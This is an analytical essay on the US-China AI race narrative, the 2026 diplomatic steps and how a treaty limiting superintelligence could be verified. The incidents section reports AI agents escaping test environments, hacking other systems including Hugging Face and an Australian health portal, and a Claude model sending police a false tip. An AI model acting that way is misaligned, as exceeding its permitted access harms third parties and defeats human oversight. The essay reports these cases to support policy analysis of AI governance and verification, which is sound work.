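Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has found that the race narrative comes mainly from American politicians and technology companies. Rendall and colleagues cite his work to support their claim that the narrative has taken hold in the United States. They quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. Meta has an interest in such measures, since a government that thinks it is in a race is less likely to regulate AI companies.

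Knowing where the race narrative began isn't enough to tell whether China is racing. China's actions are better evidence than its statements, because its government publishes much less of its internal debate than the American government does, and a country that was behind might prefer to say little.

Chinese policy has mostly focused on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they think American racing could change that.

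The main evidence on the other side comes from companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. They place Wu's announcement shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call for a ban, but he made it in September, so it can't have been a Chinese response to the statement. Most of the money was also for general cloud computing and AI infrastructure, which Alibaba would need even if superintelligence proved impossible.

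Wu's ambition is not Chinese state policy. Likewise, private American companies are trying to build superintelligence, but their government has no publicly known AGI project of the kind the commission wanted. Trump compared the Genesis Mission, which he launched in November 2025, with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. Companies can therefore race each other to superintelligence without either government having decided to race. This weakens the claim that states are already locked in a race, but it is not reassuring, because either government could stop its own companies and neither has.

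The trade in chips doesn't look like an all-out race either. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says this second-tier chip was still the most advanced China could buy. If the administration believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, it would be unlikely to sell its main rival the equipment for a share of the revenue. Officials have argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which makes much more sense in a long commercial contest than in a short race.

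China's chip purchases are also odd for a country in an AI race. Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected someone to win the race within a couple of years would buy every chip it could. But Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, because the Commerce Department had just tightened its restrictions, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

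Both governments clearly want an advantage in AI, and some of their companies are racing, but neither government has consistently acted as though superintelligence were the only goal that mattered.

### Declarations, signatures and polls

The first important sign of restraint came in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control. But it did not mention extinction or commit anyone to a limit, so it fell short of what Andrea Miotti had called an adequate result.

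Governments found it easy to retreat from Bletchley. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, which focused much less on catastrophe. Within months, both countries had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. But the institutes survived, and the British one has since published some of the most worrying tests of new models. Bletchley's most useful legacy may be the staff governments hired around that time.

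Experts and the public have been more willing to ask for limits. Roussel and colleagues list the main appeals:

- In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it.
- In May 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed too.
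- In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

No leading company paused in 2023. The executives who signed the one-sentence warning that May went on to build much more powerful systems, so signing was weak evidence of what they would do. The demands became more ambitious, from a six-month delay to a ban with conditions, but that does not show that restraint increased.

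Surveys show wide public support for restraint. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this result. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which in their model makes a moratorium more likely. The polls don't really show a rise. In 2023 about 60 percent of Americans already supported the six-month pause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. These surveys asked about different proposals, so a difference of a few points isn't evidence that opinion changed. Large majorities wanted caution throughout the years when the American government was removing rules, but few of those voters thought AI was among the country's most important problems.

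ControlAI's campaign shows what legislators did after being warned. A third of the British parliamentarians García Martínez briefed went on to support its statement, which would be roughly two dozen people. The 70 or more who now want a ban on superintelligence are about one in twenty of the members of both houses. With the 40 or so Canadian supporters, these are impressive numbers for a small organisation, even though legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than most. They are also some evidence against the backfire claim, because few politicians would have asked for a ban if frank talk about extinction usually left them wanting superintelligence for their own country.

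But legislators in Britain and Canada have no leading superintelligence project to give up. Members of the US Congress, where ControlAI also campaigns, would be restraining the world's leading AI companies.

### Incidents and resignations

Politicians gave warnings about AI much more attention in the autumn of 2026. Fortune reported in October that, as of the 16th, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The worst known cases were the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of an Australian government health portal. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal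 evaluations.

People inside the companies were speaking out at the same time. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, said there was a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken".

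The companies' leaders also changed their tone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman said he was reining in OpenAI's development too. He wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But ABC News notes that Amodei, even while slowing down, warned of Chinese companies eventually pulling ahead, which he thought would create a significant risk to national security.

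The incidents gave regulators something specific to investigate. Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", although he thought its direct effects were minor, and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. None of these officials needed a view about extinction, because they had victims, dates and computer logs. Those in America and Europe also had powers under existing laws.

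Officials had heard the warning many times, but it was more convincing when it came from someone who had just given up a job at Anthropic, at a time when AI agents were breaking into other people's computers. The earlier years of argument about loss of control also mattered, because without them officials might have treated the Hugging Face attack as one more data breach.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

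Trump's public statements about AI changed within three weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same day, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

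In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

In nine weeks he had moved from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it, which offers some encouragement to advocates who think that acknowledgement comes first. But his condition about China meant that he still ranked the danger below falling behind, so he did not yet hold the belief that the persuasion-first argument requires. By putting the head of national intelligence in charge, he also treated AI as a threat to the nation, which in Nathan Sears's theory tends to lead governments to compete.

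Trump has not explained why he changed his tone, and several possible causes coincided. Public alarm was growing, and Republicans were on their way to losing both houses of Congress in November. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but it also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups that favoured safety did well. Politicians probably noticed. Trump was also preparing to meet Xi, and if he wanted an agreement about AI, he had a reason to stop calling its dangers a hoax.

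### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, but no second round of talks is known to have followed. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks of 2026 grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Afterwards China's commerce ministry said that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain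 close communication*). Discussing AI within trade negotiations got it onto the agenda quickly, but it also ties the AI talks to the wider relationship between the two countries, whose current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. When it ended, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives much the same account but calls the technology artificial intelligence, despite the American announcement that both sides would say "super intelligence".

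The channel could be valuable even between rivals. If an American system escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent a war. Neither side has to slow its AI development to send a warning. But Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. A week later it was still unclear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

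American officials stressed that they had not accepted any outside authority. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

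Bessent had higher hopes for the November meeting in Shenzhen. In a speech on the 10th, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it would advance the Dialogue. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control.

After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for the countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It doesn't mention the military agreement. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained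 how that agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The understanding is wider than Biden's, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it still requires little of either side. Generals usually want to decide for themselves when to start a major operation, and a human who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is arguably "involved". The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

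As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the Dialogue. Perhaps officials regarded the talks in Shenzhen as the promised round, or met quietly. No exchange of testing methods has become public either. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders expect to meet again at a G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

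Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because each values AI for global competition. The record so far supports her. The two governments have agreed on steps that would help them survive an accident, but have avoided any that would make either less powerful.

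### A ban, a compact and a delay

Some politicians want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill uses "superintelligence" in the older sense, so in the month it was introduced, American politicians were using the same word for something they wanted to ban and something they wanted to win with.

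The bill has not become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. This would probably be easier to pass, and California's administration has proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek. Securitisation theory describes almost exactly this kind of appeal, and it is too early to know whether the audience will accept it.

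Britain is starting with principles. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

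The compact would be a more specific version of Bletchley, especially if the independent checks were compulsory. But Burnham needs the agreement of an American government that has told the G20 to leave AI alone. He has also indicated that international principles should come before the British law that a parliamentary committee asked for in September, so Britain may end up with neither if other countries stall. Burnham sounds sincere in his fear that AI could escape human control, and so far he has responded by proposing talks.

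The most concrete restraint came from a company. Also on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

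The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. One company can therefore make a real sacrifice by slowing down and barely change when the world faces the danger. Amodei may still have shown that a leading company can slow down publicly without disaster. Anthropic did so less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors had strong reason to object.

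### What governments gave up

Most of what changed in these years was what people said. The table sets each step beside what it required anybody to do.

| Step | New words | Limit accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Experts and public figures want a conditional ban | None |
| US-China agreement, September 2026 | Both governments will discuss AI's risks | None on development. They agreed to set up a channel for alerts |
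| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence should be illegal | None unless it passes |
| Trump's statements, September to November 2026 | AI's dangers need managing | None, and he still opposes robust regulation |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | People should be involved in major military decisions | A limit on military use, with no known means of enforcement |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Humans must always keep control | None yet |
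| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The company must pace its own progress | At least six weeks without pretraining its next model |

A change in what politicians say can still matter, because they are unlikely to legislate against losing control of AI until they can speak about it without sounding foolish. A year earlier, few heads of government would have given Burnham's speech. An incident channel could also grow into something more useful. But while governments are converging on restraint in their speeches, they have set almost no new national limits on what their own companies may build.

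Argument alone had little visible effect on the great powers between 2023 and the summer of 2026. The case for extinction risk did not change much in that time, and majorities of the public already wanted caution. Then, in the autumn, there was a series of real incidents, and insiders left good jobs to say that the danger was serious. The timing makes these the most likely causes of the great powers' change in tone. But several of them came together, and AI had also become much more capable, so nobody can say with confidence how much each one contributed.

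Trump talked to Xi despite the rivalry between their countries. The rivalry may even have encouraged him, since an accident between rival nuclear powers is more dangerous than one between friendly countries. But it also limited what he would concede. He welcomed guardrails only if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bessent told CNBC that the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but he also said that American companies had to keep their lead.

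The evidence from this period for the backfire claim is weaker than its supporters might expect. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project shows that officials can accept a forecast that AI will be enormously powerful and ignore the danger, but no government is known to have started racing because campaigners told it that AI might kill everyone. American officials raced while they disbelieved the warnings, and when Trump began to take the warnings a little more seriously, he became slightly more willing to talk. The claim may still prove right about officials who come to believe in superintelligence but trust their own side to control it.

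Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules for China to slow the country's development of advanced AI.

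## Could an agreement to limit AI be checked?

Even if the leaders of the United States and China were both convinced that a superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, each would still have to wonder whether the other was really convinced, and whether some company or army laboratory in the other country was still developing one in secret. The agreements of 2026 hardly raised this problem because they were promises to talk, which don't need inspection.

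It is much harder for a government to prove that it doesn't have a powerful AI system than to prove that it does. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) try to address this problem by focusing on computing hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and chips. They can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can account for how most of them are used, only the rest could be used for a secret project.

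### What inspectors could see

Very few companies can make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore track most new chips to the data centres that use them, although China is developing its own supply chain.

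Finding chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

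Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips were doing. Chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run a finished one, so network traffic could help inspectors tell which was happening, and slow cables would prevent large-scale training. Operators could also keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to check the records.

These checks would reveal more than whether a country was complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an analysis for War on the Rocks, explains that an inspector might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do national-security work. AI tools that help detect a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from the same records, including old records that had seemed harmless.

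| What inspectors check | What it shows about compliance | What else it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many chips exist and where they go | Manufacturing methods and military purchases |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centres are and roughly how busy they are | Little that spies could not already learn |
| Chips inside data centres | Whether a country's declarations are accurate | The location of chips that its armed forces rely on |
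| Records of training runs | Whether a run stayed within the limit | Code, data and the pace of research |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects and forbidden research | Almost anything the person knows |

Governments could start interviewing staff quickly, but Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement could rest on interviews alone, because people can be unreliable and may leak secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part, so the various checks would have to make up for one another's weaknesses.

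### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute, have written out a full treaty. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Its main provisions are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, the same limit that Miotti proposed. Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data.
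- Developers may not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Within 120 days, governments must place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. They must update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory. If they can't monitor a factory, it must stop making AI chips.
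- Governments protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.
- If there is credible evidence of a violation, inspectors may demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore easily reach the lower threshold but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

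The upper limit is so strict that between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare a related problem with nuclear inspection, where inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads. Experts have no accepted way to measure the harm an AI system might do, so the draft counts computing operations instead.

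The draft treaty has a serious weakness, which is that inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of every member of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China. Each could veto an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block action over biological weapons in the Security Council. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still spy on each other, but it would keep inspectors out of the undeclared sites that these inspections are meant to reach.

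### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues want computers, not people, to examine what a data centre has been computing, so that they can confirm compliance without revealing secrets. Both sides would still have to inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. The scheme would work like this:

1. While a data centre is working, special hardware produces a short code called a cryptographic commitment. The code acts as a fingerprint of the data and programs in use, but does not reveal them.
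2. The country under inspection later sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. A computer there confirms that the data matches the fingerprint, so the country can't substitute something innocent.
4. The computer tests the data against the treaty's rules and reports only the result.

The country doing the checking can keep its tests secret too, which makes it harder for the other side to prepare for them.

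Some of the newest AI chips can already produce such fingerprints through a feature called confidential computing. Adding new features to chips would take years, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Engineers could instead attach devices to a data centre's network. These devices can use older, simpler chips that both countries could make together, and they might be ready within months, though nobody knows how hard it would be to install them everywhere.

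In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes some progress since. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on one another's private data without revealing the data, and all three could inspect the code. Harack thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese hackers.

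Scher and colleagues, by contrast, say their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They can say so because the treaty would put foreign inspectors inside data centres and switch off any chips that nobody could check. Harack and colleagues would also need inspectors to examine the hardware, but they aim to check even very sensitive computations without exposing them, which is harder.

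### When less hardware is enough

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week. To keep the same control over what people could build, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about 5 after one year, and to less than one after three. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

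Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Daley adds that some models now gain abilities by spending longer on a question, without a new training run, so training is a useful warning sign but won't remain a reliable measure of what AI can do.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments must restrict the research as well. Their draft would allow work on particular uses such as medicine but restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Anyone training above the lower threshold could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They think governments could interview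 many of them and keep track of where they work.

This is the least convincing part of the draft. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI. Inspectors also learn less from counting researchers now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 it was not obvious that they could do much to advance superintelligence. If that has changed, inspectors would have to check what people use the models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

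Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so they would extend the checks to small sites. That would make a treaty last longer, but it would not help once a gaming computer was enough for training.

### Civilian and military uses that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe had already placed AI in their "dead zone" for arms control. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, they call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's other weapons, but one who examines a general-purpose AI model might learn military and commercial secrets.

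They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to use special hardware or carry a digital watermark. Companies might join so they could sell to governments. The cartel could make AI-enabled weapons easier to limit, but it wouldn't stop a company from building a superintelligence on ordinary civilian hardware.

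The institute's draft partly avoids their objection because it bans every training run above the limit, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a run is civilian or military. Interwar inspectors likewise wouldn't have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones if all motor vehicles had been banned.

Even under a general ban, armed forces would have to let somebody check their data centres, which could expose secrets. The draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring monitored data centres in containers, which an army could move to secret locations. They expect that even after five years of work, the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons would be limited.

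### Whether a small violation could be decisive

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI treaty, and one hidden project might be enough to win the race. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe accept that an agreement is possible only if a cheat's secret lead would be short and bring a limited advantage. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden model only after its makers have trained and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

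Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a country with 1,000 hidden H100s, a number that governments might fail to find, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. But companies have already trained larger models without a catastrophe. A run 100 times larger would occupy the same chips for more than three years, which would give spies and whistleblowers time to notice. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, though, three years from now those chips could train an equally capable model in about six weeks. A small violation therefore becomes much more dangerous if the restrictions on research fail. The draft sets its limit so low because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be.

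A country could also leave the treaty openly and use the chips it still had. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft would instead require countries to gather chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if necessary. This would bring back the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but only against countries that broke the rules.

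Persuasion would also help with verification. If both governments were sure that a secret superintelligence would destroy its makers, inspectors would mainly guard against leaders who changed their minds or who thought their own scientists could control it.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance they would accept. During the test-ban debates, opponents argued that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley says this was a real possibility, but opponents emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the treaty. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict inspectors, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics then demand more inspection, and the fear of spying grows.

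### Which has to come first

Some evidence suggests that verification must be ready before governments will commit. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of checking it, which took decades. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced their report, says countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. Scientists also spent two decades developing and testing verification methods that later became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. But good verification does not guarantee that governments will want to be bound. The test ban treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

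People who design ways to verify AI agreements mostly take that willingness for granted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly assumes committed support from key decision-makers. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence and transparency.

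Whether an agreement could be checked depends partly on cost. Research on verification is fairly cheap and began before governments were alarmed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, published a month before GPT-3's release. The technology industry developed confidential computing for commercial reasons. Putting new equipment in every large data centre and building a neutral data centre with a rival would cost far more, and governments are unlikely to pay for that unless they already want a treaty.

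Even frightened governments could not set up a complete system for checking an agreement at once. Harack and colleagues think serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checking. Until then, governments would have to either let foreign inspectors see sensitive work or switch off their chips. These methods are expensive and expose more secrets, so only very frightened governments would accept them. If better tools were ready, less frightened governments might agree to a limit. Research now could therefore reduce the persuasion needed later, though it can't replace it. American and Chinese engineers could begin joint tests through the US-China dialogue before either government limits anything.
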